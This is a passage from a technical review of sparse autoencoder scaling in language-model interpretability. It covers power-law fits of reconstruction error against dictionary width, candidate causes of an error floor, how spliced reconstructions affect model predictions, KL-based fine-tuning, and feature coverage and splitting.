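Halfway along the labelled range, the highest and lowest of these curves are only about 0.012 apart, but they imply very different limits on how much further training can help. If the error is now 0.24, more compute could eventually remove all of it if there is no floor, about 62% if the floor is 0.09, and only about a third if the floor is 0.157. A higher floor also goes with a steeper exponent, so the figure of 3,800 is no more certain than the floor of 0.09.

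Gao and colleagues got better fits by adding a floor, which is evidence against the zero-floor row, but the height of the floor is still uncertain. The estimate depends on how much the curve bends, and a few points at either end can change the bend. The smallest SAEs in the compute series were off the trend. In the width series, they trained only to within some tolerance of convergence, so if the widest dictionaries stopped slightly further from their limits than the others, the fitted floor would be too high.

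Data from more widths would help, since *The Geometric Wall* had too few to estimate a floor for more than six of its 68 layers. Fitting width and training together, as Koriagin and colleagues did, would also help. Their formula has one term that shrinks with the number of latents, another that shrinks with the number of training tokens, and a single floor. Repeated tokens count for less than new ones. With 96 runs on Llama-3.1 8B, they obtained a floor equivalent to a normalised error of 0.24, while their lowest measured error was 0.28. This approach separates error due to too little training from error due to too few latents, which a width curve alone can't do. The floor is still an extrapolation, though, and applies only to one layer and one sparsity level.

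### Is it fair to compare errors across widths?

Gao and colleagues themselves call the compute-optimal approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. A language model's loss measures the quality of its predictions, which are mostly what people want from it, whereas people train an SAE for its latents and use reconstruction only as a means of finding them. A wider dictionary is also a looser bottleneck, so errors aren't comparable across widths. This matters most when researchers use error to choose the width, because they will then tend to favour wide dictionaries. Training to convergence doesn't make the errors comparable, but it leaves the choice of width to other criteria.

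Comparing dictionaries with equally long descriptions gives a rough estimate of the effect of the looser bottleneck. Specifying which 32 of 16,384 latents are active takes about 330 bits, which is enough to specify only 19 or 20 of a million latents. At k = 32, OpenAI's width formula gives an error of 0.51 for the narrow dictionary and 0.36 for the wide one. Reducing k to 20 for the wide dictionary raises its error to 0.39, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement remains. The estimate ignores the sizes of the active latents and extends the formula to a smaller k than OpenAI tested. It also measures only how efficiently the SAE describes the activations, not whether the latents are useful for interpretability.

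Anthropic's teams defended using their loss as a proxy for an SAE's usefulness. Templeton and colleagues found that, with a reasonable weight on the L1 penalty, SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, fewer active latents per token and fewer dead ones. They based this on experience with their own SAEs and had little confidence that the measure was the best available. OpenAI's objection applies despite the L1 penalty, which depends on the total activity of the latents and not on the number the SAE can choose from. Lindsey and colleagues also warned that the link between loss and usefulness might not hold at sufficient scale, and recommended continuing to inspect latents by hand.

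The proxy is easiest to defend when comparing training methods at the same width and sparsity, because neither SAE has a looser bottleneck. It is weaker evidence for choosing between 1 million and 16 million latents, the decision that compute-optimal allocation is supposed to guide.

In practice, Gao and colleagues would prefer to stop training somewhere between the compute-optimal point and full convergence. In their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, single latents that could predict labelled properties of text began to develop only after about 10 billion training tokens, which suggests one reason not to stop too early.

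## Why does error follow a power law, and why does it level off?

Some concepts are far more common in text than others. If each latent added to a dictionary captures the next most common concept, each reduces the error by less than the one before, and under simple assumptions the error follows a power law. This explanation does not predict that the error levels off. Proposed causes of the leveling off include noise in the activations, curved structure that sums of fixed directions fit badly, and errors that the SAE itself introduces.

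### One latent per concept

Number the concepts from most to least common, and suppose that concept i is present on a fraction p_i of tokens, where

p_i = c × i^(−(1+α))

Here c is a constant, and α describes how quickly the frequencies fall. (In earlier sections α stood for the width exponent, which now has to come out of the derivation.) Michaud and colleagues start with the case where every concept is either absent or present at strength 1, and one latent reconstructs it perfectly. A concept without a latent then adds 1 to the squared error whenever it is present. The best use of n latents is to cover the n most common concepts, which leaves the error from all the others:

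error = sum of p_i over all i > n ≈ (c/α) × n^(−α)

The approximation replaces the sum with the area under the curve i^(−(1+α)) from n onwards. The width exponent therefore equals α. With α = 0.5, for example, a dictionary four times as wide has half the error.

On this account, OpenAI's exponent of 0.163 at k = 32 would mean that concept frequencies fall as i^(−1.163), slightly faster than under Zipf's law, where a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. When frequencies fall this slowly, rare concepts together make up a large share of all occurrences, so a dictionary has to cover many of them to reduce the error much. The account also fits Anthropic's finding that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

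But the derivation leaves out sparsity, although on GPT-4 the width exponent rises with k. It also assumes that all concepts are equally strong. If strengths differ, the power law has to hold for frequency multiplied by squared strength, which is a less familiar quantity than word frequency. The derivation also predicts that error falls to zero instead of leveling off.

### Concepts that take up many latents

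Some concepts may need more than one direction. For instance, a language model could represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. A manifold can be a curve, a surface or a similar shape with more dimensions. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle, each latent came to fire on one arc. Adding latents divided the circle into shorter arcs and kept reducing the training loss slightly, until there were dozens of latents.

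An SAE with a limited width therefore faces a choice between covering a common manifold more finely and covering a rarer concept for the first time. To analyse this choice, Michaud and colleagues adapted a theory of neural networks by Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. They assume that each latent serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular directions. Real SAEs break both assumptions, for example through feature absorption, but with them the total loss becomes a simple sum:

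loss = sum of p_i × L_i(n_i)

Here n_i is the number of latents that go to concept i, and L_i is the loss remaining on it. The n_i add up to the width n. Frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)), as before, and the loss on each concept falls as n_i^(−β). If β is small, a concept can take up many latents while its loss falls only slowly.

At the best allocation, one more latent reduces the loss equally wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a latent would help. The gain from one more latent on concept i is β × p_i × n_i^(−(1+β)). Setting this equal for all concepts gives

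n_i ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Let D be the number of concepts found, meaning the rank at which n_i drops to about one. Then n_i is about (D/i)^γ, and the width is

n ≈ D^γ × (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + D^(−γ))

What happens next depends on whether α or β is larger:

- If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets grows as D^(1−γ). The width is then proportional to D, so doubling the dictionary doubles the number of concepts found. The error falls as n^(−α), as in the simple case.
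- If β is below α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. The width then grows as D^γ, so the number of concepts found grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)). Most of the remaining error comes from the common manifolds, and it falls as n^(−β).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the number of concepts found grows as n^(1.2/1.5), or n^0.8, so making the dictionary 64 times as wide yields about 28 times as many concepts. The table compares this with the case where every concept needs only one latent.

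| Width multiplied by | Concepts found, one latent each | Error left, one latent each | Concepts found, β = 0.2 | Error left, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times | 50% | 3 times | 76% |
| 16 | 16 times | 25% | 9 times | 57% |
| 64 | 64 times | 13% | 28 times | 44% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 times | 3% | 256 times | 25% |

In the β = 0.2 case, the most common concept takes about 22% of a very wide dictionary, and its share stays the same as the dictionary grows. Michaud and colleagues simulated a much more wasteful case, with a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most common concept was a manifold and every other concept needed one latent. When β was far below α, the dictionary found only 3 million concepts, so about 97% of its latents went to that one manifold.

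Error follows a power law in both cases, with an exponent equal to the smaller of α and β, so we can't tell from the error curve which case applies. An SAE with a width exponent of 0.2 could be finding new concepts in proportion to its width or dividing up old ones.

### Are real SAEs wasting latents on manifolds?

Answering this requires estimates of α and β for real activations. For α, Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. On logarithmic axes, the slope of frequency between the 100th and 10,000th latents was −0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000. They suggest that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one concept. However, the slope in their formula is −(1+α), so the measured slopes would imply a negative α, which the model doesn't allow. Feature absorption and the division of manifolds also distort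 the frequencies, as they point out, so the slopes don't give a reliable estimate of α.

Michaud and colleagues also consider the exponents at which language models improve with size, which earlier studies reported as 0.07 and 0.34. These exponents would indicate α if the concepts in activations were also the units that language models learn one by one, an assumption the researchers call highly speculative.

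Estimates of β depend on the shape of the manifold. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with an exponent of only about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. This is below every positive estimate of α above, so such manifolds would take up most of the latents in a wide dictionary. But all points on these surfaces are the same distance from the centre, which corresponds to a concept always appearing at the same intensity. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Such a manifold would leave most latents free for other concepts. Michaud and colleagues consider varying intensity more realistic and this result probably the strongest argument against the wasteful case.

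If many latents divided up one low-dimensional manifold, their directions should also lie close together. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found no large group of latents that point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbours. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours were dead.

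This is stronger evidence against fine divisions of circles and other simple shapes than against divisions of larger ones, because even ten thousand random directions in eight dimensions typically have a nearest neighbour at a cosine of only about 0.94. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, and nobody can yet tell from a gain in reconstruction how many new concepts have been found.

### Why the exponent differs between layers

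The width exponent also varies between layers of the same model. *The Geometric Wall* fits it layer by layer in Gemma 2. At k = 50, the exponent starts high near the input, falls to a low point in the middle layers and peaks about five-sixths of the way through. An exponent from one layer of GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to its other layers, let alone to other models.

The researchers link these differences to the shape of the activations. Using 50,000 activation vectors per layer, they measured intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary around a typical point. Curvature is how far the cloud of activations bends away from a flat patch. To estimate curvature, they fitted one flat subspace to each point's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then measured how much more variance the second subspace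 left out.

Layers with higher curvature have lower width exponents. Curvature alone explains 87% of the variation in exponents between layers left out of the fit on Gemma 2 9B (R² = 0.87), and 98% on Gemma 2 2B. A single missing layer is easy to predict because adjacent layers resemble each other, so a stricter test left out whole blocks of layers together with their immediate neighbours. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together still reached an R² of 0.96 on the 9B model and 0.83 on the 2B model. The best prediction from a layer's position in the network reached 0.18 on 9B and did worse than guessing the average exponent on 2B.

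These results show that geometry carries information that a smooth trend with depth captures poorly when extrapolated, but they don't show that geometry causes the differences. Geometry could not predict what was left after removing a flexible curve in depth, and depth could not predict what was left after removing the effect of geometry.

A more serious limit is that most layers have only two widths, so a shallow slope could come from either slow improvement or a high floor. Fits with a floor were possible at three layers of Gemma 2 2B. As curvature rises across these layers, the exponent falls by almost half in fits without a floor but barely changes in fits with one. Curvature at these layers seems to be associated with a higher floor and to have little connection with the rate of improvement.

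The number of training tokens also differs by width. Google used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with up to 16,000 latents, 8 billion for those with 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion for those with a million. If 4 billion were just enough at 16,000 latents, then by OpenAI's rule for tokens to convergence, SAEs would need about 15 billion at 131,000 and 60 billion at a million. This shortfall probably makes the exponents too low. If it affects all layers equally, comparisons between layers still hold. But SAEs may also converge more slowly on highly curved layers, in which case differences in convergence would produce part of the correlation.

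### Separating dimension from curvature

Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together across Gemma's layers, so the same researchers built 150 artificial manifolds in which the two vary independently. Each starts as a flat patch with 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space. The researchers bent all but 13 of the patches with smooth waves of a chosen height. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 latents, using the same stopping rule at every width.

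How fast the error fell depended mainly on the manifold's dimension. Among the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension accounted for 82% of the variation in the rate, compared with 9% for curvature. This agrees with Brill's theory, in which the error on a manifold of dimension d falls as n^(−c/d) for some constant c, so β is smaller when the dimension is higher. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error that remained at 4,096 latents, and dimension for 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the flat patches almost perfectly, with normalised errors below 0.00002.

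The proposed mechanism also explains why the analysis left out manifolds with six or fewer dimensions. Near any point, a d-dimensional manifold looks like a flat patch with d directions. Slightly further away, it can bend into up to d(d+1)/2 more. The active latents can cover all of these directions if their number, k, is at least d + d(d+1)/2. For six dimensions, this total is 27, which is within the limit of 32 active latents. For seven, it is 35, so the latents can't cover all of the bending.

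The experiment shows that curvature can leave a persistent error even when training is equal across widths. However, the error remaining at 4,096 latents is only a proxy for a floor, and real activations may be much less smooth than these manifolds.

### What could cause the floor?

The error can't have a strict floor, because an infinitely wide dictionary can reconstruct any activation exactly, even on a curved manifold. The SAE can choose different latents for each point, so *The Geometric Wall* goes too far in arguing that, for small k, curvature leaves a residual even with infinitely many latents. Its conclusion is more cautious and says that widening reduces the error from curvature only slowly over the widths people can train. A fitted floor is similarly best understood as a part of the error that falls too slowly for the data to show any change.

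Training on too few unique tokens, like stopping too early, can make error appear to reach a floor. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1 8B, Koriagin and colleagues trained every SAE on 128 million tokens in total but varied how many of them were unique.

| Latents | 1 million different tokens, repeated | 128 million different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.420 | 0.361 |
| 32,000 | 0.413 | 0.339 |
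| 64,000 | 0.414 | 0.335 |

With only a million different tokens of training data, quadrupling the width lowers the normalised error by just 0.006, and a fit to those runs would put the floor near 0.41. With more varied data, the errors of all three SAEs fall well below 0.41. If tokens are independent, a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of a million, and repeating the sample doesn't add it.

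For well-trained SAEs, Gao and colleagues tentatively suggested that the error levels off because of noise in the activations. They imagine activations as a mixture of components with varying amounts of structure, down to completely random noise. They trained SAEs on random vectors with 768 numbers, the same length as the activation vectors of GPT-2 small. The width exponent was about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on the real activations. At those rates, making an SAE 64 times wider removes 15% of the error on noise and 66% of the error on real activations. In a mixture of the two, the error on the structured part shrinks faster, so the curve flattens towards the nearly constant error on the noise.

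Curvature is another possible cause. It could produce persistent error without any randomness, even if the subject model used every detail of its activations. Both explanations can be true. In the terms of *The Geometric Wall*, random noise is completely flat, but its error falls very slowly because it has as many dimensions as the space allows.

### Splitting the error into parts

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) first looked for the best linear map from an activation vector to the SAE's error vector. If an SAE ignored certain directions, such a map could predict the missing part from the activation. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

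Widening the dictionary mainly reduces the linear part of the error. In middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with the number of active latents fixed, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. It fell somewhat at other layers, although there were fewer SAEs to compare. A curve fitted to the total error on the 9B model levelled off above the constant nonlinear part, which suggests that some linear error would also remain in very wide dictionaries.

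To explain this pattern, Engels and colleagues divide the error by its source:

- Concepts that the dictionary has not yet learned. This part shrinks with width.
- A dense component of the activations, which might be noise or anything else that a few directions can't represent.
- Error that the SAE introduces by getting the directions or strengths of its learned concepts slightly wrong.

To test whether their method could separate these sources, they used an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations, so they knew every concept in them. They removed latents to imitate a narrower dictionary and added known amounts of noise. Noise in the activations showed up mostly as lasting linear error, and noise in the reconstruction mostly as nonlinear error. The correlations between the added and estimated amounts were 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on sums of random directions, so it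 depends on real activations resembling the output of an SAE.

If this reading is right, much of the error floor at those middle layers comes from the SAE itself. Poor selection of active latents seems to explain little of it. When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for better latents and values, the total error fell by 3 to 5% and the nonlinear part hardly changed.

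The nonlinear error isn't pure noise either. Reconstructions from earlier components of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of it. A new SAE trained on it alone explained about 41%, compared with 46% for an SAE trained on the linear error. This fits the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned concepts, but the difference is small. Both kinds of error also worsened the subject model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so interpretability researchers can't ignore either one.

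### Which observations would decide between them?

One way to test whether curvature causes the floor is to vary k, the number of active latents. If it does, the floor should drop sharply once k is large enough to cover the directions into which the manifold bends. For the Gemma layers with fitted floors, which have intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 26, this should happen at a k between 135 and 377. Noise has no such threshold, so its contribution to the floor should decline gradually as k increases.

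OpenAI's fitted floor for GPT-4 falls only from 0.20 to 0.16 as k rises from 32 to 512. If GPT-4's activations had a similar dimension to Gemma's, this would be evidence against curvature as the main cause of the floor. The evidence is weak, because Gao and colleagues did not report that dimension and their formula assumes the floor changes smoothly with k. A better test would estimate the floor separately at each k, using SAEs on a layer of known dimension.

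Comparing floors across many layers would also help, provided that each layer had SAEs of several widths trained to convergence. Curvature should then predict the floor among layers with the same intrinsic dimension. Fitted floors currently exist for only three layers in each Gemma model. Ranking these layers by floor gives the same order as ranking them by curvature or by intrinsic dimension, and three layers would match any given order by chance one time in six.

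Engels and colleagues' split alone can't show whether the error comes from noise or curvature, because nobody knows which part would contain the error from a curved manifold. The curvature is present in the activation vector, so a linear map might recover some of it. Applying the split to the artificial manifolds from *The Geometric Wall*, where the curvature is known, would show where that error falls. Another way to distinguish noise from curvature would be to replace the SAE's decoder with one that can follow curved shapes, using the same number of active latents. On new text, such a decoder should remove error due to curvature but have little effect on error due to noise.

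Comparisons between layers also depend on how researchers measure error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can hold up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's activations. An SAE can explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction, and its error floor will look far lower than an equally good SAE's on another layer. *The Geometric Wall* reduces this problem by leaving out the tokens with the most extreme errors, and its results barely change with a measure that ignores the length of the vectors. Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. At the same k, this lowered the error on the remaining directions by up to 33.9%, so in the affected models part of the apparent floor came from how the SAE was trained.

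## Does the language model run better on reconstructions from wider dictionaries?

At a fixed sparsity, a language model predicts text better when it runs on reconstructions from a wider dictionary, but it improves slowly as width grows. Even on reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. On Gemma 2 2B, a short final round of training on the model's predictions probably helps as much as making the dictionary several times wider.

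### The splicing test

To measure the effect of an SAE on the subject model, researchers splice it into the model:

1. Run the subject model on a text up to the SAE's layer.
2. Replace each token's activation vector x with the reconstruction x̂.
3. Run the remaining layers on the reconstructions to get a probability for every possible next token.
4. Compare these probabilities with those of the unmodified model.

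The simplest comparison is delta loss, the average increase in the model's loss. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. The other common measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities. If the original model gives token i the probability p_i and the spliced model gives it q_i, then

KL = sum of p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)

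Suppose the original model gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 and two wrong words 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model swaps the probabilities of the two wrong words. Delta loss is zero because it depends only on the correct word's probability, which is still 0.5. The KL divergence also depends on the wrong words' probabilities, so it is 0.4 × ln 4 − 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.42.

### From reconstruction error to predictions

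Gao and colleagues found that both measures follow a clean power law in reconstruction error when only the width varies. They tested this with 128 active latents on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, though they were less confident in the GPT-4 runs. If delta loss is c × L^m, where L is the reconstruction error and c and m are constants, it falls as a wider dictionary reduces L. But if L levels off at a floor B, delta loss levels off at c × B^m.

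The relationship between reconstruction error and delta loss depends on the type of SAE. At the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs had lower delta loss than SAEs with other activation rules. The relationship also no longer holds when researchers change k, the number of latents kept, after training. Gao and colleagues increased k in trained TopK SAEs. A slightly larger k reduced reconstruction error, but a much larger k increased it substantially, while delta loss worsened less. Training had never used the values of the lower-ranked latents, which may be why adding them hurt reconstruction.

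Normalised error also does not predict delta loss across layers. In GPT-2 small, delta loss generally grew with depth, even at the last layers, where normalised error fell. Within layers of Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream had higher delta loss than SAEs on the output of a single attention or MLP sublayer, although their normalised errors were roughly comparable. This is probably because one sublayer adds only a small part of the residual stream. Comparisons of width should therefore use SAEs from the same layer and the same location within it.

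### Why "loss recovered" flatters SAEs

Many papers report the fraction of loss recovered instead of delta loss:

fraction recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

The "loss with zeros" is the model's loss after replacing every activation vector with zeros. On the residual stream, this erases everything the earlier layers computed, so the loss becomes very high and almost any SAE looks good by comparison. For example, suppose a model's loss is 2 and rises to 12 with zeros. An SAE that raises it to 3 recovers 90% of the loss, yet the typical probability of the correct token falls by 63%.

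OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss on this measure. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced model. They found that it would need 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so even a small increase in loss can correspond to a large reduction in compute.

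An SAE may damage different abilities from those that a shorter training run would leave out, so the 10% figure does not mean that the spliced model has lost the particular abilities GPT-4 gained from the other 90% of its training. The figure also comes from one SAE that had not converged, so it can't show how much compute each doubling of width recovers.

The damage grows when researchers splice in several SAEs at once, as they might to trace a computation through many layers. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) tried this on Llama-3.1 8B in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs with 131,072 latents, 50 of them active per token. The model's loss was 3.55 with three SAEs and 7.83 with seven.

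### The Gemma Scope width ladder

To study width, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of six widths, doubling from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At each width they trained several SAEs, using the same set of sparsity penalties each time. The million-latent SAEs in Gemma Scope aren't part of this comparison because they were trained with a different range of penalties.

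For the 9B model, Lieberum and colleagues plotted delta loss against the average number of active latents, with one curve per width. At a given sparsity, wider SAEs preserved the model's predictions better. Google DeepMind released the SAEs and the curves but did not fit a scaling law to them, so the release includes no exponent for delta loss.

The narrowest SAEs were trained on half as many tokens as those of the other five widths, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of the first doubling of width. It probably understates the benefit of the largest widths, because those SAEs were furthest from convergence.

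McDougall and colleagues found the same trend in Gemma Scope 2, Google's later SAEs. Wider SAEs preserved the predictions of Gemma 3 1B better, as did SAEs with more active latents.

Lieberum and colleagues warn against assuming that the widest feasible SAE is best, even though these results seem to favour it. They say a wide SAE may use its extra latents for feature splitting or for frequent combinations of concepts, and that it is unclear whether this helps or harms practical uses.

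Wider SAEs also tend to have their largest errors on the same tokens as narrower ones. Engels and colleagues compared errors token by token for SAEs of different widths on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents. Multiplying a narrow SAE's errors by a constant predicted a wider SAE's errors well, although less well when the widths were far apart.

### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

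How much a reconstruction error changes the model's predictions depends on the error's direction as well as its size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2 small's activations with SAE reconstructions changed its predictions much more than replacing them with random points at the same distance from the original activations. This suggested that SAEs were systematically losing information the model needed, and that lower reconstruction error might not make them more faithful.

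Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but questioned the comparison with random directions. A random direction is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations, while real activations vary much more along some directions than others. The model may barely respond to changes along directions it seldom uses.

They therefore tried two more realistic kinds of random error: the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data, and the difference between two artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Neither used the activation being tested, because subtracting that activation has a large effect of its own, which had distorted an earlier baseline.

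Compared with these baselines, SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, they changed the predictions about as much as the artificial differences did, though how closely the two matched varied between layers. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from the directions in which activations vary, not from a defect specific to SAEs.

This is only partly reassuring. If an SAE kept the information that matters most to the model, its errors should do less harm than a typical realistic change of the same size, but the errors of ordinary SAEs don't seem to. Lee and Heimersheim varied the number of active latents but did not isolate the effect of width, so it's unknown whether errors of the same size become less harmful as the dictionary grows.

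### Training on the model's predictions

One way to make errors less harmful is to include their effect on predictions in the training loss. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the reconstruction term with the KL divergence between the spliced and original models. Training changes only the SAE.

On GPT-2 small, this reduced delta loss by more than 55% at the same number of active latents. Braun and colleagues also compared three SAEs with roughly similar delta loss:

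| Training loss | Active latents per token | Live latents | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and reconstruction at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained on KL divergence alone needed less than half as many active latents as the ordinary one. However, it reconstructed the activations of later layers much worse, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. An explanation based on such an SAE might not describe what the original model does. Adding later-layer reconstruction error to the loss largely fixed this.

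End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, so Braun and colleagues checked whether ordinary SAEs would do as well if given more resources. Neither widening them from 46,080 to 76,800 latents nor doubling the training data noticeably improved them. This is the closest direct comparison between the two approaches, but widening by a factor of 1.7 is a weak test. Even with the exponent of 0.26 that Gao and colleagues found for TopK SAEs on the same model, that increase would reduce reconstruction error by only about 12%.

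Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper method. He trained the SAE on reconstruction error as usual and added KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss for this stage is

(squared error + a × KL) / 2

where a is recalculated for every batch to make the two terms equal in size. This reduced delta loss by 20 to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents and 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160. At k = 20 it did worse and had not fully converged.

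### Does fine-tuning recover more than widening?

No published experiment compares a fine-tuned SAE with a series of much wider ones, but the width exponents allow a rough estimate. *The Geometric Wall* found exponents of 0.12 to 0.23 for Gemma 2 2B at k = 50 in its fits without a floor. If delta loss falls in proportion to reconstruction error, reducing it by 20% requires a dictionary about 3 to 6 times as wide, and reducing it by 50% requires one about 20 to 320 times as wide. A floor could make the 50% reduction impossible at any width.

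These multiples assume that delta loss is proportional to the error. If delta loss instead falls as the square of the error, each multiple shrinks to its square root, and halving delta loss would take a dictionary about 4 to 18 times as wide. The exponents come from JumpReLU SAEs, while Karvonen's tests at these sparsity levels used TopK SAEs. Even so, fine-tuning probably reduces delta loss more than one or two doublings of width would, using a small part of the training budget.

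Much of this gain does not require new latents. Karvonen still got more than half of it when the change to each of the SAE's weight matrices was limited to rank two, so that it could combine only two directions. A small correction to the SAE's output achieved about 60% of the gain on its own, but added little after fine-tuning. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on reconstruction share a source of error that is easy to correct.

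Chen and colleagues corrected the mismatch by making small changes to the language model instead of the SAE. On Gemma Scope SAEs, this reduced delta loss by 30 to 55%. With seven SAEs spliced into Llama-3.1 8B, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78. The drawback is that the latents then describe the modified model, not the original.

Fine-tuning removed the largest share of delta loss in narrow SAEs, but the share did not vary much with width. Wide SAEs therefore seem to contain the same kind of correctable error as narrow ones, and the gains from widening and fine-tuning should largely add up.

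However, lowering delta loss by fine-tuning may not make the latents more useful. On SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, Karvonen's fine-tuned SAEs improved on some tasks and got worse on others. SAEs trained end to end from the start did notably worse than ordinary ones on several tasks, although the language model predicted text about as well with their reconstructions as with those of the fine-tuned SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving activations along latent directions changed GPT-2 small's predictions less for SAEs trained only on KL divergence than for ordinary SAEs.

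McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned only a few of the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, with an adjustable weight on the KL term. This extra training could easily affect delta loss more than a fourfold difference in width does, so anyone using the collection to measure the effect of width should first check which SAEs had it.

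## What do the extra latents represent, and can they be explained?

Some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary represent concepts that a narrower one missed, usually rarer ones. Others represent finer versions or combinations of concepts the narrower dictionary already covered. Individual latents in wide dictionaries are about as easy to explain as those in narrow ones, or easier. But general concepts can become harder to find, because a general latent may not fire on inputs where a more specific latent fires instead.

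### How common does a concept have to be?

Templeton and colleagues compared their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. To check whether a concept had its own latent, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the explanation was specific to the concept. An explanation that named Feynman only as one example of a mid-20th-century physicist did not count.

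They tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequent concepts nearly always had a latent, while very rare ones usually did not. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

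| Latents | Live latents | One divided by the number of live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If 65% of the latents died in training, as in the largest of these SAEs, the full dictionary would need almost 3 billion latents.

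Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, its training data must grow in proportion to its number of latents, n. OpenAI's token budgets on GPT-4 grew only as n^0.65, so with 16 times as many latents, a concept 16 times rarer would appear only about 38% as many times during training. An SAE's error may therefore level off before its rarest latents have formed.

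The threshold roughly fits Michaud and colleagues' model of how an SAE allocates its latents. In that model, the frequency of the rarest concept with a latent falls as n^−(1+e), where e is the width exponent. With an exponent of 0.16, going from 1 million to 12 million live latents would lower the threshold about 17-fold, compared with about 11-fold in Anthropic's data. But we can't determine from either the threshold or the error curve how many latents divide up common concepts.

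Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

A reconstruction can still contain a concept that has no latent of its own, because several latents can identify it together. In one example from the paper, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City. Coverage therefore measures how many concepts a researcher can look up through a single latent, and is a weaker measure of how much information the SAE keeps.

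It's also unclear whether it is a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data or in the model's that matters. Anthropic trained the SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Claude's training data, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. If it's the SAE's data that matters, researchers interested in a rare topic could train the SAE on more text about it instead of widening the dictionary.

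### Feature splitting

A wider dictionary also adds latents for concepts that already had one, a pattern called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their 1-million-latent SAE. The 4-million-latent SAE had two in its place and the 34-million-latent SAE had eleven, all with related meanings and directions close to the original.

Splitting can be useful for studying a narrow topic. For example, detecting whether the model is representing a particular part of San Francisco requires more than one latent for the city. But splitting also makes it harder to detect San Francisco in general, because that now requires finding and combining eleven latents.

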